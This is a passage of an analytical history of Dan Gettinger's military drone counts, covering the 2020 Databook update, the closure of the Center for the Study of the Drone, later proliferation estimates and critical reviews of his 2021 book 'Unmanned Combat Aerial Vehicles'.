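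The UN Panel of Experts on Libya gave its report to a Security Council committee in late October, and the UN released it in December with the panel's *Letter dated 29 November 2019 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2019). The report came too late for the Databook, which has no profile of Libya.

In the update, Gettinger put the panel's findings into a single row, which lists the Bayraktar TB2 as a Class III drone made by Baykar of Turkey and introduced in 2019, with 12 aircraft operated by the air force. In a note below, he wrote that at least 12 TB2s had reached Libya, that GNA air force personnel operated them, and that anti-aircraft fire had brought down several. Binnie (2019) went further in the Janes article, reporting that Turkey had lost many of its TB2s in Libya since June.

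So the 12 is a count of deliveries, and a reader who skipped the note would overestimate how many drones could still fly in March 2020. Who flew them was also less clear than the row suggests. In a list of recent crashes elsewhere in the update, Gettinger listed "Turkey / GNA" as the operator of two TB2s lost over Libya.

The row added one to Gettinger's totals for countries with military drones and countries with Class III drones. The same aircraft also added two entries to the list of bases, Misrata and Tripoli's Mitiga airport. For Misrata he printed a satellite image of a TB2 taking off, and for Mitiga he cited a Twitter post from a satellite intelligence company.

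Gettinger also added a table of armed drones to the update. Ten countries operated them, 20 had operated them before or were buying or developing them, and 18 had drones that could carry weapons but apparently did not arm them. He left loitering munitions out of this table, although the Databook counts them as Class I drones.

Callamard gives a total of 102 countries with military drones, the same as in Gettinger's update. Her total of around 40 with armed drones is consistent with the figures of ten and 30 in his Databook.

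### Counts since 2020

Gettinger's count of every country with a military drone has no obvious successor. According to Nonproliferation eLearning's *Uncrewed military systems*, part of a European online course on arms control, it has become almost impossible to use unclassified sources to track who has bought military drones, and many projects that tried have stopped. The course gives only a rough estimate of more than 100 countries.

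*States operating armed MALE drones*, which the British campaign group Drone Wars updated in November 2026, is the most useful current list, but it covers only armed medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones. These are large reusable aircraft such as the American Reaper and the TB2. The list has entries for 54 states, and eight more are close to joining them. Twenty-four countries have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey since the start of 2021.

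The 54 are not comparable with the ten countries in Gettinger's table of armed drones because Drone Wars counted more broadly. It included Kazakhstan, whose drones may not be operational, and Jordan, which has reportedly withdrawn its drones from service. Gettinger put countries that did not seem to arm their strike-capable drones in a separate column. Adding them to the ten gives a fairer starting point of 28, and the number has still almost doubled since then.

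The Australian Army Research Centre gives a far higher figure of 118 nations with armed military drones, up from "more than 40" in 2024. A jump that large is implausible if both numbers count the same thing. The 118 may include loitering munitions, or even unarmed drones, in which case it would be closer to an update of Gettinger's 102.

The main suppliers have also changed. CNAS, the Center's partner on the 2017 drone database, has since recorded 633 drone transfers between 1995 and September 2023. Its *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) shows that Turkey had overtaken China as the largest supplier by 2021. Drone Wars' *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) likewise found that Chinese exports of large armed drones had declined as Turkey took over the market. Yet Udinmwen (2026), in *Most U.S. drone shipments went to Ukraine while Iran’s went to Russia*, reported SIPRI data in which the United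 States and Iran accounted for 86% of military drone exports. These findings can all be right, because Turkey has sold to many countries, while American and Iranian exports went mostly to Ukraine and Russia respectively.

Several of the newcomers Gettinger found in 2020 were in Africa, where countries have since bought many military drones. *Africa’s Drone Revolution, By the Numbers* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes an open-source dataset of 1,959 military drones that 34 African countries have acquired since 1980, including 1,054 bought between 2020 and 2026.

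Gettinger's total for aircraft is now the most outdated of his figures. SIPRI's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a survey of developments in 2025, found that manufacturers were producing and exporting armed drones at much higher rates than before. In *Skydagger*, published on the Greek defense site Onalert in November 2026, Δημητράτος reported that one Turkish company had delivered 75,000 "kamikaze" drones to 30 countries since 2024. That is more than three times as many drones as Gettinger could confirm worldwide in 2019. Because these drones destroy themselves in use, it is even harder to estimate the number in stock from the number delivered than it was for the TB2s in Libya.

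## The Center's closure and Gettinger's later work, 2020 onwards

The Databook update of March 2020 was one of the last things the Center published. Newsletter subscribers already knew that the Center was closing, because its *Weekly Roundup 3/10/20* (2020) had announced that the newsletter would end on March 30 "as the Center winds down its operations" and asked anyone who wanted a continuation to fill in a survey.

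The Center kept publishing in those last weeks. The March 10 issue introduced Holland Michel's *Unarmed and Dangerous*, and the Center's *Weekly Roundup 3/16/20* (2020) introduced the third edition of Gettinger's count of public safety agencies. The editors reported 688 more agencies than in the previous edition, although the published totals differ by 668. The Center's *Weekly Roundup 3/30/20* (2020) led with the Databook update and was the final issue "for the time being".

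The Center for the Study of the Drone stopped active operations in spring 2020, according to a notice on its website. The notice does not give a reason for the closure. The site remains online as an archive, without updates "until further notice".

### The 2020 interview

In *Five Good Questions*, an interview with the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, Gettinger described how military drones were changing. The interview is undated, but it is probably the one Bard College publicized on May 22, 2020, in *Dan Gettinger ’13 Answers Questions about Drones and Other Unmanned Systems*. The interviewer began by crediting him with a count of "up to 30,000" military drones, but his estimate was probably more than 30,000.

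Gettinger said drones were spreading partly because the technology had become easier to obtain, so more countries were making their own. Some were adapting consumer drones, and the United States was supplying its partners. Ten years earlier, Israel had been the one main exporter. Now China was starting to export in earnest, and Turkey and Russia wanted to sell theirs abroad.

He was right about Turkey, which soon became the largest supplier. Russia instead became a major customer. John Ringquist's commentary, posted alongside From Balloons to Drones' *The Shahed Lesson*, describes how Iran's Shahed-136, a drone that destroys itself in the attack, affected Russia's war in Ukraine.

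Gettinger also said the usual idea of an armed drone was out of date. For years it had meant a large aircraft like the Reaper with anti-tank missiles, but Turkey was fighting effectively with small and mid-sized drones. Weapons light enough for small drones to carry made this possible. Gettinger called the change in munitions an evolution, "not really a revolution". Heavier weapons were also in development. Turkey said one of its future drones could carry cruise missiles, and the United States was adding missiles with a longer range than the Hellfire.

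Drones were also taking on more tasks besides firing weapons. They relayed communications, found targets for artillery, and pointed lasers at targets to guide weapons from other aircraft.

### The book and its definitions

Gettinger returned to these subjects in *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles*, a book Harpia Publishing released on October 27, 2021. The 184-page illustrated hardback is the first volume in a series of reference handbooks. Gettinger again worked from public sources, but he covered only armed drones and those that might carry weapons in the future.

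The first chapter, about a dozen pages long, sets out definitions and trends. Gettinger separates UCAVs, which are reusable, from loitering munitions. He sorts UCAVs into the same three weight classes as in the Databook, but sorts loitering munitions into micro, tactical and strategic categories. This improves on the Databook, which put small reconnaissance drones and loitering munitions together in Class I.

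Each aircraft also has a letter for its status. According to Hobbs, in *Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles*, a review for the Australian Naval Institute, A means in service, B under development and C a concept. Hobbs found a mistake on page 9, where the two main definitions are swapped, so the loitering munition is described as reusable. Gettinger gives the correct definitions a few lines later. Hobbs also thought the distinction between a loitering munition and a guided missile was unclear.

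### What Gettinger counted

The book covers 96 UCAVs. Altieri (2023), in *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles*, a review for the US Army's Aviation Digest, writes that they come from 59 producers in 27 countries. Verjans (2021), in *289th Review Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles*, writes that manufacturers had unveiled nearly three-quarters of the 96 since 2015 and that the number of countries producing UCAVs had doubled since then.

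Hobbs found that roughly a third of the book's entries were in service, a third were in development and a third were only concepts. The defense blogger Corporal Frisk (2022) noticed that Gettinger had included nearly every project with a mock-up, or even a fairly convincing computer image. Altieri's statement that 59 entities "produced" the 96 aircraft is therefore too strong.

The selection also affects the finding about 2015. Gettinger profiled aircraft that were in service or under development in 2021, which excluded most projects abandoned years earlier but included recent proposals, even those that would later fail. A catalogue compiled this way would contain a high share of recent designs in any year. The number of armed drones was certainly growing, but the share unveiled since 2015 probably exaggerates how fast.

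*Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles* reports that about 25 countries had UCAVs, mainly from the United States, Turkey and China, according to Duggan's (2023) review in the Journal of Strategic Security. In the Databook update 18 months earlier, Gettinger had listed only ten countries operating armed drones and another 18 that had suitable aircraft but apparently did not arm them. If the 25 includes some of those 18, much of the apparent increase comes from a change in what he counted.

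The book also covers 57 loitering munitions. Fifty have fixed wings, six have rotors and one is a hybrid. About half weigh between 2 and 20 kg, and the rest between 20 and 150 kg.

Gettinger's survey of 80 other munitions was the newest part of the research, and Harpia presented it as the first comprehensive study of the weapons that UCAVs carry. These weapons range from grenades and mortar rounds to glide bombs, air-to-ground missiles and air-to-air missiles. Gettinger argued that lighter weapons were increasing the number of armed drones in two ways. Armed forces could fit them to aircraft that previously could not carry weapons, and designers could build smaller drones around them for combat units to launch in the field. Counting aircraft would not reveal the newly armed ones, because armed forces can add weapons to reconnaissance drones they already own.

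The "loyal wingman", at the other end of the scale, is a drone that accompanies a piloted aircraft on combat missions. Duggan reports that these drones can fly at two and a half times the speed of existing Class III armed drones.

### The catalogue and the theaters of war

The second chapter, 132 pages long, lists manufacturers alphabetically by country, beginning with Armenia, where Pride Systems had produced two UCAVs. Each aircraft's entry has a color photograph, a short description, and a table with its class, status, dimensions, speed, range and armament.

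Gettinger ends each description with his sources, most of them online. This makes the book easier to check than the Primer.

The catalogue covers many systems in little detail. Corporal Frisk, who had received a free review copy, recommended it as a reference work and enjoyed finding rarities such as Georgia's TAM T-31. But he warned that it gives only basic facts about each system, even the important ones, and that readers who wanted history or military doctrine should look elsewhere.

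Gettinger's last chapter, 19 pages long, covers the wars in which armed forces had used these weapons, starting with Afghanistan and Pakistan from 2001 to 2021 and continuing through Iraq, Libya and other parts of Africa and the Middle East. For each theater, he records who flew which aircraft and briefly recounts their operations, sometimes giving the number and type of attacks. Corporal Frisk learned most from the pages on less publicized African conflicts and found little new on the famous wars.

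Duggan, then a visiting assistant professor at Anna Maria College in Massachusetts, was more enthusiastic. He called the book "well-organized and comprehensive" and an invaluable resource for practitioners, scholars and students. He noted, without criticism, that ethics was beyond its scope. Leaving ethics out is reasonable for a technical handbook, but it is a marked change from the Center's early years, when its founders taught drones alongside philosophy and art.

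### Risk and deniability

Gettinger argues that leaders can take risks with armed drones that they would not take with a pilot on board. Zenko and Kreps had already argued much the same, as the Primer reported in 2014. Duggan supports the point by noting that the United States spends 82.5% less to run an MQ-9A Reaper than a piloted combat aircraft. But a leader weighing a dangerous mission is likely to worry less about running costs than about the death or capture of a pilot and the price of replacing the aircraft, which Duggan also mentions.

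Later research supports Gettinger's argument. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, examined drones and statecraft in his book *The Remote Revolution*. In the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says that, with drones, countries are "increasing the range of situations in which leaders are willing to deploy military force". He adds that the resulting confrontations do not necessarily escalate, though many people expected them to.

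Duggan was less convinced by another of Gettinger's claims, that armed drones give states plausible deniability in conflicts with weaker opponents. Duggan objected that very few groups other than states had armed drones, so in most cases no one but the state involved could have been flying one.

More non-state groups had armed drones than the objection implies. Harpia's description of the book refers to "state and non-state actors" fielding UCAVs in the Caucasus, the Middle East and North Africa. Gettinger had followed these groups for years. His 2016 guide to Syria and Iraq described fighters turning hobby drones into flying bombs, and *A Brief History of Hamas and Hezbollah's Drones*, which he wrote with Holland Michel, reported that both groups were developing and operating drones aimed at Israel.

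A state can act through such groups by supplying drones for them to launch. Global ECCO's *Rogues with Robots* reports that Iran supplies drones to Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis in Yemen, and describes almost daily drone attacks on the United States and its partners in the Middle East after the war between Israel and Hamas began in October 2023. Rassler and Veilleux-Lepage (2025) argue in *On the Horizon* that changes in drone technology are still making it easier for states and other groups to attack in larger numbers, at higher speed and over longer distances.

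Duggan's question also assumes that only one state could be responsible. Several foreign governments were intervening in Libya, and it was not always clear who flew the Bayraktar TB2s. The Center's March 10 newsletter had linked to an article on the website War on the Rocks in which Wolfram Lacher argued that drones gave the intervening states "a degree of deniability".

"A degree" is about right, since UN investigators traced the TB2s to Turkey. Duggan's doubt is also stronger if it applies only to UCAVs as Gettinger strictly defines them. Many of the drones that armed groups use are improvised or destroy themselves in the attack, whereas a large reusable aircraft with guided missiles still suggests that a state was involved. Gettinger's claim is strongest where several states operate the same model or where a state has armed a proxy.

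### What came after the book

The book's only weakness, according to Duggan, was that it came out too early to cover the full-scale war in Ukraine, which began in February 2022. Corporal Frisk expected it to remain the main reference on the subject for quite a while, but Hobbs thought it would date very quickly. He had already read about an aircraft that was missing from it, the Bayraktar TB3, a Turkish drone designed to fly from a ship.

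Hobbs was closer to the truth about the catalogue, because the war changed both the scale and the technology of drone attacks. For example, Ringquist writes that in 2024 the Houthis threatened merchant vessels in the Red Sea with the Shahed-136, the same Iranian drone that Russia used in Ukraine.

The other major development is in how drones find their targets. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, relayed a New York Times investigation which found that artificial intelligence running on Nvidia technology had guided the drone without a human operator. The drone was heading for propane tanks at a gas station but hit a wall and exploded. Yildirim writes that this could be the war's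 first reported case of a fully AI-driven system killing civilians.

Cataloguing weapons by their physical features has a limit. The Zaporizhzhia drone's weight, speed, range and warhead would not distinguish it from a drone that a person steers.

### Gettinger's roles after the Center

Harpia's biographical note for the book, reproduced by the Australian bookseller Abbey's, describes Gettinger as a researcher on manned and unmanned aerospace systems and defense policy. It says he is currently an independent consultant and an analyst at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, and calls him the "former co-director" of the Center.

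The Mitchell Institute describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, but part of its mission is to educate people about "the essential role of aerospace power" in securing American interests. The Center had no comparable position to promote. The evidence for Gettinger's post at the Institute is the publisher's biography, which does not describe his work there or give his start date.

The biography printed with Altieri's review in late 2023 is less reliable than the 2021 one. It still lists Gettinger as co-director of the Center, more than three years after it closed, and describes him as "currently engaged" in a study of drone proliferation. It also adds that he co-founded the Drone Research Network. The text probably dates from his work on the Databook, so his last confirmed roles are the two in the 2021 biography.
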